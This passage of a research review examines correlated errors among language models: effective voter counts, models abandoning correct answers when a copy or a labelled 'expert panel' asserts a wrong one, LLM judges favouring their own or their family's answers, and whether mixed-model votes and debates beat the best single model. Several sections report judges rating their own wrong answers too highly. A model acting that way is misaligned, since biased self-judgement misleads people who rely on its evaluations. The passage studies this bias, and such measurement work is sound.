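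Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates are consistent with this. Three copies that debated ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reflected alone. By the formula, those figures correspond to a rho of at least 0.90 with debate and at most 0.38 without it. The correlation without debate is much lower than in the Fermi study, partly because they kept only questions on which the copies had initially disagreed, which removes most of the questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

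Without such controls, the reports alone can't show whether they rest on independent evidence or repeat one source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the same set of reports can arise either way, and that the two cases can call for different conclusions. Bara also had a language model write up to 32 reports on a single document and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94.0 per cent of the time with one report and 26.3 per cent with 32. When the reports drew on 16 separate documents, treating them as independent did almost no harm.

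### Where a single correlation falls short

The formula for the effective number assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation on every kind of question. Li and Hai (2026) dropped that assumption in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models (20 of them open-weight) asked to approve or reject claims, maths solutions, programs and answers. For each pair of models, they estimated one correlation for items that deserved approval and another for items that didn't.

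As an extreme hypothetical case, suppose each of five agents approves 80 per cent of good programs and 25 per cent of bad ones. If all their votes are independent, unanimous approval is about 335 times as likely for a good program as for a bad one. Now suppose the agents still judge good programs independently but all approve the same bad ones. All five then approve 33 per cent of the good programs and 25 per cent of the bad, so unanimous approval is only weak evidence of quality. A four-to-one vote would be much stronger evidence, because the agents never split on a bad program. No single rho could describe this group, because its votes are independent on good programs and identical on bad ones.

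On average, Li and Hai found little difference between the two kinds of item. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although the difference could be larger for individual pairs. These correlations are between the hidden scores assumed to underlie each vote, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures above. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00.

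Using a separate correlation for each pair of committee members still improved prediction. Li and Hai estimated the correlations on half of the items and predicted how serious each committee's mistakes would be on the other half. The predictions accounted for 96.7 per cent of the variation with a separate correlation for each pair, 90.6 per cent with all pairs in a committee treated alike, and 84.0 per cent with no correlation.

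### When a shared error looks like persuasion

Shared errors can also make a copy look more persuasive than it is. Suppose a receiver gives the right answer, A, 55 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent, C 3 per cent and D 2 per cent. When it answers A and a copy of it disagrees, the copy will have said B in 89 per cent of cases. B is also the answer the receiver is most likely to switch to if the experimenter just asks again. A different model might have said C, which the receiver would rarely choose by chance. The receiver would then appear to follow its copy more than the other model, even if it ignored both.

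The plausibility of the asserted answer also matters when the receiver does respond to it. Hu and Qu's test with a random wrong option indicates roughly how much, averaged over their six small models.

| Harmful revision | Receiver's most probable wrong answer | Random wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 66.5% | 60.7% | 5.8 |
| Numbered persons | 57.4% | 48.7% | 8.7 |
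| Named people chatting | 66.8% | 61.2% | 5.6 |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 73.5% | 5.9 |

Plausibility added 6 to 9 points regardless of the supposed speaker. This falls well short of explaining the whole effect, since random wrong answers still overturned most right answers in three of the four conditions. But it is about half the 12.9 points that the expert panel added, so researchers could easily confuse the two effects if plausibility varied with the speaker.

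The real contribution may be larger. If the random draw can include the receiver's favourite wrong answer, it lands on that answer a third of the time on a four-option question, which dilutes the comparison. The favourite was also usually a distant second. When a model gave up a right answer, it had initially put 90 per cent of its probability on that answer and 6 per cent on the answer asserted in the lines. Copies tend to disagree on questions where the model's probability is split much more evenly.

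That creates a second problem when comparing copies with strangers. If a copy gets a question wrong, the receiver had a fair chance of getting it wrong too, so a receiver that was right was probably unsure. A stranger will also make mistakes on questions where the receiver is sure. Suppose receivers abandon unsure answers 50 per cent of the time and sure ones 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the speaker. If copies are wrong only on the unsure questions and strangers are wrong equally often on both kinds, copies will overturn 50 per cent of right answers and strangers 30 per cent, a 20-point gap that would look like a preference for copies.

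The matching control removes both problems. The experimenter collects answers from a copy of the receiver and from a different model, and keeps only the questions that the receiver got right and the other two got wrong with the same answer. The receiver then sees each message in a separate trial, without a label. The question, the receiver's uncertainty and the asserted answer are now the same, so any remaining difference in the receiver's response must come from the messages' arguments or wording. Showing only the answers would remove that difference too, and the experimenter could then add the labels "a copy of you" and "a different model" to test the effect of the stated source alone.

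Earlier experiments used parts of this design. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), hints attributed to different sources, including an expert and a majority, all pointed to the same wrong option on each question. Given the expert hint, a Gemma model switched to that option in 66.0 per cent of the cases it had got right under a neutral prompt, and Claude and Qwen models did so in 37.0 per cent. But the paper doesn't report how often the models switched to that option without a hint, so some of those switches might have happened anyway. In the label test by Gong and colleagues, 49 of the 51 answers that changed under the teammate label matched the draft's wrong answer. If a copy of the model had written the draft, shared errors could explain part of a count like that, so the matching control also needs to repeat the question without the draft and count switches to the asserted option.

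Questions on which two models make the same mistake tend to have one very tempting wrong answer, so a result based on matching may not hold for more ordinary questions. Matching also discards a lot of data when the models are dissimilar, because they seldom make the same mistake.

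## Do model judges favour their own kind, or miss shared errors?

Shared errors also cause trouble when one model marks another's work. Developers often use a language model as a judge, to score answers or pick the better of two, because human marking is slow and expensive. Judges tend to pick their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. The judge may be biased, but its answer may also be better, or it may be unable to tell which answer is better. A model that gets a physics question wrong will probably struggle to see that another model's solution is right, whether the wrong answer it is compared with is the judge's own or a third model's.

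### When a judge deserves its own vote

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, coding and factual questions, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven open-weight judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges saw each pair in both orders, without model names.

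The more accurate judges voted for themselves more often, and those votes were usually correct. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct 96.6 per cent of the time. But when Qwen was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still voted for itself in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent across all the maths problems.

Suppose a judge's answer is the better one on 80 of 100 questions. The judge votes for itself on 76 of those 80, and on 14 of the other 20. It has voted for itself 90 times, 10 more than it deserved:

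bias = (share of questions it lost × rate of voting for itself on those) − (share it won × rate of voting against itself on those) = 0.20 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies a similar correction to open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, by subtracting the rate at which a panel of three other models prefers the judge's answer. Neither correction explains the 70 per cent in the example, though. The judge may favour its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, in which case choosing at random would already produce 50 per cent.

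### Swapping in another model's mistake

To separate those two possibilities, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compared each wrong answer with the same better answer from a third model. If it votes for the wrong answer equally often in both cases, its vote doesn't depend on whether it wrote that answer.

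excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62.0 per cent chance of voting for its own wrong answers and a 42.7 per cent chance of voting for other models' wrong answers, an excess of 19.3 points. More than two thirds of the apparent bias appeared even when the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35.5 and 35.2 per cent, an excess of only 0.3 points.

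Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 16 models and nine datasets, reproducing four earlier studies: the two above, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's experiment on news summaries. Most of the judges were open-weight models from 2024, and the rest included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which answers were worse.

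The paper describes its headline figure of 89.6 per cent in two ways. The abstract ties it to the results that stayed statistically significant, while the introduction gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. The results support the introduction. The paper lists how far the control reduced self-preference for each combination of judge and dataset, and these reductions average 89.6 per cent without the four results on news summaries.

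That average includes reductions of more than 100 per cent, which occur when a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own. Comparing the averages directly avoids this problem and gives nearly the same result. Over the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own wrong answers 38.8 per cent of the time on average, while the average excess was 4.8 percentage points, about 88 per cent lower.

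However, the control may remove more than uncertainty, because a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will also vote for it regardless of who wrote it.

The excess remained significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. The table shows the excess in percentage points for the judges that took the three tests with checkable answers. Asterisks mark significant values.

| Judge | Maths (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (MBPP+) |
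|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8* | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3* | 6.6* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9* | 6.9* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* | 17.1* | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0* | 19.3* | 10.3* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 | 7.3* | 6.5* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3* | 9.0* |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4* |

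The remaining bias is mostly in Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters and in the two largest Llama models. Gemma 2 9B shows none here, but it had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and smaller excesses on translation and truthfulness. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B also kept a significant excess on those three tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on the news summaries, voting for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own.

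Chen and colleagues reported that judges vote for their own wrong answers less often if they reason before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues tested five judges with reasoning and found that the excess fell on MMLU for all five but rose on maths for three. This comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more wrong answers than those without.

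### When the judge's answers are the answer key

A judge can also inflate the scores of related models without favouring them. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each provider on the Helm leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key for marking the other models. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from its own provider, while more accurate models scored too low.

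The size of the error follows from the definitions:

marked accuracy − true accuracy = P(model gives the judge's wrong answer) − P(model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose a judge marks answers correct when they match its own, and it is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including 5 that the judge missed, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on another 12. The judge credits it with 55 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for a score of 67, which is 7 too high. A stronger model is right on 90, including 13 that the judge missed, and shares 5 of the judge's wrong answers. It scores 82, which is 8 too low. Models from the same company share more wrong answers, so a judge gives models from its own company more credit for wrong answers.

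This is an extreme case, because the judge never reads the other models' work. A judge that does read it may recognise a good solution even if it got the question wrong itself. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, judges that had answered a question incorrectly still chose the better answer more often than not.

### Crossing judges with authors

Open-ended tasks often have no agreed right answer, so researchers need another way to account for answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, both to write answers and to judge them. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge marked its own answers, so the experiment tests whether judges favour other models from their own family.

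The obvious measure takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the others. But a judge from a strong family will support that family more even if it is perfectly fair. Awuni and colleagues instead take one author family and compare its own judge with the other three. The table shows both measures, with support being the share of comparisons that a family won. (The last column is partly calculated from the published figures.)

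| Author family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Same author, different judges | Same judge, different authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

When the family that wrote the answers is held fixed, all four families of judges favour their own, and Qwen and Yi have the same bias of 7.6 points. The obvious measure of bias makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

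The true preference may be larger than these figures. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so on 78.8 per cent. Awuni and colleagues count those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also any family preference in them.

More recent models show the same pattern with their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, models ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

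Counting wins would again have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its rivals' answers, but the other judges usually put it first too, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above 18.8 per cent of its rivals' answers, yet still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them highly if it scores the other answers even lower.

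Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it doesn't show why the judges disagree. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe, it may recommend the drug in its answer and then miss the error when it judges that answer, while other judges may catch it. The model would then rank its own answer too high without favouring its own work. The model could also be right and the other judges wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished the physician review that could help settle this.

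### Labels that say "yours" or "another model's"

In those rankings, the judges could still respond to the style of an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, each repeatedly picked 20 ingredients from the same 200 one-sentence options. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

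Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Most of these differences reflected quality, since nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores. After adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

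They then varied the announced source independently of the true one. For each judge, they paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored similarly. The judge scored each selection once labelled as the judge's own and once labelled as another language model's, and repeated this three times.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
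|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.4 points, whichever model had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference, as expected, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs that the judge already scored alike. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label.

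The labels also affected scores for research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real name of the model that wrote each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may not recognise its own name, and the reputation attached to a name could also affect the judgement. The label "your own" avoids both problems, so it tests self-preference more cleanly, but it is less realistic for a judge that normally sees no label or only a model name.

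### Equally wrong but not equally convincing

A judge model can rate one wrong answer as more plausible than another. Its own wrong answer was plausible enough for it to generate, while it may easily identify another model's as wrong. The judge would then vote for its own wrong answer more often, even if it could not detect which model wrote either one. Some of the excess that Roytburg and colleagues found could therefore come from this difference in plausibility.

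They checked this by keeping only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. Averaged over the maths, knowledge and coding tests, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. For the other eight judges, the difference was zero or negative. The plausibility of the conclusion can't explain the preference in those three models, but they might still rate their own reasoning or wording as more convincing.

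Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability that they gave to tokens of other families' text. When the researchers controlled for this, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61 per cent. This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference, because a judge may find the same text both predictable and good for other reasons. Controlling for human opinions of quality didn't reduce the effect at all in the 248 comparisons where this was possible.

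Matching answers on overall quality leaves the same gap. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, led by LongCat-Flash-Chat at 30.7 points. Nine significantly favoured other models' answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 22.9 points.

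The subtraction does not remove a judge's general preference for longer answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general preferences in both style and length. Their baseline uses every pair of other models' answers twice, designating each answer in turn, so the judge will choose the designated answer half the time however strongly it prefers longer ones. A judge with this preference will therefore still appear to favour itself if it writes long answers, and to favour others if it writes short ones.

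Making the answers alike in style doesn't stop a judge from finding its own errors plausible either. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But the judge's preference for its own wrong answers rose when it paraphrased its rival's answer, which should have removed the remaining differences in style. Without those differences, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it already agreed with.

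## Does mixing different models remove the problem?

Mixing different models usually reduces the errors that agents share. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and a model acting as judge may miss errors it would make itself. But different models are rarely equally capable, so mixing also introduces a capability gap. If a mixed group does well, its members may be correcting each other's mistakes, or the result may come from one strong model.

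Suppose three copies of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time always agree, so their majority vote is also right 90 per cent of the time. A mixed group keeps one copy and adds two models that are each right 75 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to any other model's. Both weaker models are right on 56.25 per cent of questions, which settles the vote. Exactly one of them is right on another 37.5 per cent, where the strong model has the deciding vote and is right 90 per cent of the time, which adds 33.75 per cent. The total is again 90 per cent, so the benefit of fully independent errors only offsets the lower accuracy of the weaker models. If those models were right 80 per cent of the time, the vote would be right 92.8 per cent of the time, and at 70 per cent it would be right 86.8 per cent of the time. Real models share errors, so in practice the weaker models have to be right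 more than 75 per cent of the time for the mixed group to match the three copies.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems where one model merges several answers into a new one. More diverse sets of models could do better when model quality was held fixed. But choosing models for diversity could bring in poor ones, and the result could be worse than merging repeated answers from the best model.

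### The case for mixing

An earlier paper on such systems, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), reported that several different models consistently gave better results than repeated answers from one. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) argued for mixing models in debates. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models from 2024. No method beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They suspected that debate was failing because all the agents ran on the same model.

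They therefore had the software pick either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability each time an agent had to speak, and changed nothing else. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | All GPT-4o mini | All Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
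| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed version with the average of the two single-model versions, and reported that mixing improved every method by a relative 2.7 to 8.2 per cent. But a group that contains a strong and a weak model should beat that average whenever it leans towards the strong one. Against the better single-model version, mixing gained about 2 points with two methods and almost nothing with ChatEval, and lost 1.7 points with AgentVerse. Across the 36 individual benchmark results, the mixed version beat the average in 35 but the better single-model version in only 13.

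Their results also include a vote over repeated answers from GPT-4o mini alone, without debate. This vote averaged 80.4 per cent on the seven benchmarks where they used voting, and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0 per cent on the same seven.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared a mixed panel with the best and worst single-model panels, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a standard debate on text questions, the worst panel scored 63.6 per cent, and the best and mixed panels both scored 72.9. Across three debate methods, each tried on text and on images, the mixed panel beat the best single-model panel once, tied once and lost four times. It always scored far above the worst panel, so mixing mainly protected against a bad choice of model.

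### A diversity score that mostly measures weakness

Developers sometimes choose which models to combine by using a diversity score. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined whether five such scores contain any information beyond the models' accuracy. Four of them start from a table that sorts N questions by which of two models got them right:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
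|---|---|---|
| First model right | a | b |
| First model wrong | c | d |

disagreement = (b + c) ÷ N

double fault = d ÷ N

strict diversity = (b + c + d) ÷ N

Disagreement here means that exactly one model is right. Double fault is the share of all questions that both models get wrong, whether or not their wrong answers match. Strict diversity is the share of questions that the models don't both get right. It gives odd results, as three invented pairs of models show.

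| Out of 100 questions | Strong pair | Weak pair | Weak pair with identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | 48 | 60 |
| Exactly one right | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 28 | 40 |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Strict diversity | 16% | 52% | 40% |

The last pair fails on exactly the same questions, so neither model can ever correct the other. It still gets a much higher diversity score than the strong pair, because it is wrong more often. Adding up both models' errors counts b and c once and d twice, which gives:

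strict diversity = 2 × (1 − average accuracy) − double fault

In Kim's data, the score was almost the same quantity as low accuracy, though the formula doesn't force the two to match exactly, since double fault can vary too. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim tried every possible group of three and counted a vote as right if at least two members were right.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
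|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Rank correlation between strict diversity and low average accuracy | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Groups whose vote beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain over the best member (points) | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |

A vote among three models differs from the best model's answer only when the other two outvote it. This helps when the best model is wrong and the others are right, and hurts in the reverse case. The harmful case was 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as the helpful one.

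Picking the best member after seeing all the results slightly overstates its performance. When Kim picked it using half the questions and tested it on the other half, votes beat it more often, but still in only 16.2, 12.8 and 3.4 per cent of groups.

Newer models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of questions.

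### What is left after adjusting for capability

In Kim's unadjusted correlations, groups with more disagreement gained less from voting on all three benchmarks, but those groups also had weaker members. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the average accuracy of the group, more disagreement went with a better vote on MMLU-Pro (correlation 0.29) and TruthfulQA (0.25), but not on MuSiQue (−0.13). More double faults went with a worse vote on MMLU-Pro (−0.40), TruthfulQA (−0.52) and MuSiQue (−0.18), though the MuSiQue result could be chance.

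So it does seem to help if models of similar ability fail on different questions. But part of this result is arithmetic. A vote of three is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Let D be the average double fault over the three pairs, and F the share of questions that all three get wrong. Adding the pairs' double faults gives 3D, which counts a question once if exactly two members fail and three times if all three do. Subtracting 2F removes the extra counts, so the vote is wrong on 3D − 2F of the questions. If B is the best member's accuracy, then:

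gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

With B and F fixed, more double faults must lower the gain, whatever the models or questions, so the negative correlation is unsurprising. Its size is still informative because F varies along with D, but the correlation shrank to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07 when Kim adjusted for the accuracy of all three members. In an exploratory test on held-out questions, none of the five diversity scores noticeably improved predictions of the gain once those three accuracies were known. A developer who knows each candidate's accuracy would apparently learn little more from such a score.

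### The same models without the discussion

Kim's models never saw each other's answers, and a discussion might make better use of their differences than a vote does. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two with the same models on each side. They drew teams from 19 open-weight models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, most of them under 15 billion, and never put two models of the same lineage in one team. (They give the number of mixed teams as 230, which apparently includes 80 control groups that only voted, since their results cover 150 debating teams.)

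In the main comparison, three different models debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. In the control, the same three models each answered three times separately, and all nine answers went to a vote. Over 80 teams and four sets of maths and knowledge questions, debate scored 88.4 per cent and the vote 89.4. The 1.04-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and on a second set of questions the difference was 0.93 points. Debate also takes more computation for the same number of answers, because the models have to read one another's work. In the paper's single-model comparisons, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting.

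| Strength of the three members | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| All strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| One strong, one medium, one weak | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| All medium | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| All weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Teams with stronger members were more accurate, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that capability matters and diversity doesn't. The table supports only the claim about capability. All of these teams included models from three different lineages, so comparing them can't show how a less varied team of equal strength would have scored.

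Debate beat voting by 0.44 points in all-strong teams. In teams of four models with the weakest one duplicated, debate won by 2.8 points on MMLU but was about equal to voting overall. With so many combinations of team and task, one or two such wins could appear by chance.

Some weak and medium teams beat their best member by 10 points or more, but each team had nine answers and the best member had only one. Llama 3.2 3B's score on school maths rose from 46 to 85 per cent when it voted over nine of its own answers, so a large part of the teams' gains may come from the extra attempts rather than from mixing models.

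A technical fault can also look like a failure of debate. Transcripts grow each round, and in some early runs they filled the model's context window (the most text it can process at once). The agents then returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. Debate among copies of one model trailed voting by 1.84 points before this was fixed and by 0.06 points afterward.

### Discussion helps mixed groups, but the best model still wins

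Discussion among different models sometimes gives more accurate answers than averaging their initial ones. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The agreed estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the plain average of the same models' opening estimates. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking. The same happened when the models rated conference papers and the researchers compared their ratings with the human reviewers' decisions.

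Three copies of Gemini estimated the number of disks more accurately than the mixed groups did, so this result isn't clear evidence for diversity. Both results would make sense if discussion moved the mixed groups towards Gemini's better estimates. A plain average gives the best member a third of the weight, but a discussion can give it more. Groups of copies have no better member to move towards. The gain might then come from the capability gap, much as receivers in the matched panels of Nilayam and colleagues gained from a stronger peer. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from a benefit of differing errors. Separating them would require three different models that are equally good at counting disks.

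The best model alone beat the mixed discussion in three of the four tasks, but the best model varied by task. Gemini was best at counting disks and forecasting World Cup results but worst at rating papers, where Claude was best. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues therefore recommend mixing models as a way to do well without knowing in advance which one is best. This is a good reason to mix models for a new kind of task, but a weaker one when a developer has a few hundred marked questions. In Kim's held-out test, the member that did best on one half of the questions matched or beat the group's vote on the other half in at least 83 per cent of groups.

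### Which comparisons does a mixed group need?

Suppose models X, Y and Z debate and score 84 per cent, while three copies of X score 86, three of Y score 78 and three of Z score 70. The mixed group beats the average of the three single-model groups by 6 points, but replacing Y and Z with copies of X would have raised its score by 2. An experimenter therefore needs to test a group of copies of each model in the mix. Testing copies of only the model with the highest solo score isn't enough, because another model may gain more from debate.

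Comparing the group with its best member working alone shows whether the group was worth running. If X scores 84 per cent with a single answer, the debate has used more compute without improving on that score. A vote over separate answers from X, Y and Z then shows whether any gain came from discussion or just from collecting more answers. The vote should use the same number of answers as the debate and, ideally, the same number of tokens.

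None of these comparisons isolates the effect of diversity, because X, Y and Z also differ in ability. To isolate it, the experimenter can pair X in turn with two partners that are equally accurate on the task, one from X's own model family and one from another. If X does better with the partner from the other family, a difference in the partners' accuracy can't be the reason.

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, though. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found that errors had an average correlation of 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of choosing groups from 23 models on hard science questions. Adding models nearly always made the result worse relative to the group's best member, and single-family groups did best on this measure. Those groups were limited to the few models available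 in each family, which may explain part of their advantage. The experimenter should therefore also measure how often each partner fails on the same questions as X.

Chen ran the closest thing to a matched test, and it provides the best evidence that diversity itself can help. One group combined answers from six different models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent, and the other combined repeated answers from the single best model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between the repeated answers. With three answers in each group, the mixed group won in all 60 ways of splitting the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On maths questions, where the models' errors overlapped more, its advantage was 2.0 points and could be due to chance. Chen considers the effect supported in one setting but not yet established.

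### A right answer somewhere in the group

Defenders of mixing can reply that the failure lies in how systems combine the answers, since a majority vote is a crude way to use different models. In each of Kim's groups of three, on all three benchmarks, another member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. A selector that always picked a right answer when the group had one would therefore outscore the best member in every case.

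The room for improvement can be large. On 330 maths problems, the best of Chen's 67 models was right 83.6 per cent of the time, and at least one model was right on 94.8 per cent. The limit for any method that picks one of the members' answers is:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of questions that every member gets wrong

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how much mixing models could improve on the best single model, because in a large enough group at least one model will guess right. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of the questions. Even so, the best model scored about 77 per cent without options, roughly 10 points below the share of questions that at least one model got right.

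The selector has to identify which member is right on a particular question, and so far this has proved difficult. Chen tried four routers, programs that choose a model after reading the question. One captured about 9 per cent of the possible gain, which could be chance, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, received a description of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best model overall. Choosing after the models have answered is also difficult. Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failed debates. In 17, a right answer had come up but was not chosen in the final step. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions.

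Simple improvements to voting help a little. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the member's solo accuracy, voting's lead over debate in teams of three grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points. On tasks where software can test an answer, such as programming, a system could gain much more by keeping whichever answer passes.

A second attempt by the best model might also have been right, however, so a perfect selector choosing among different models' answers should be compared with one choosing among repeated answers from the best model. Going by Chen's correlations, the mixed group would probably keep an advantage. If two answers are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.80, as for repeated answers from one model, at least one is right on about 88 per cent of questions. If their errors correlate at 0.42, as for different models of similar accuracy, at least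 one is right on about 92 per cent.

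## How would one experiment separate all these causes?

One experiment can test every explanation for the small model's switch from B to C in the opening case if the experimenter records the peers' messages and later replays them to the receiver.

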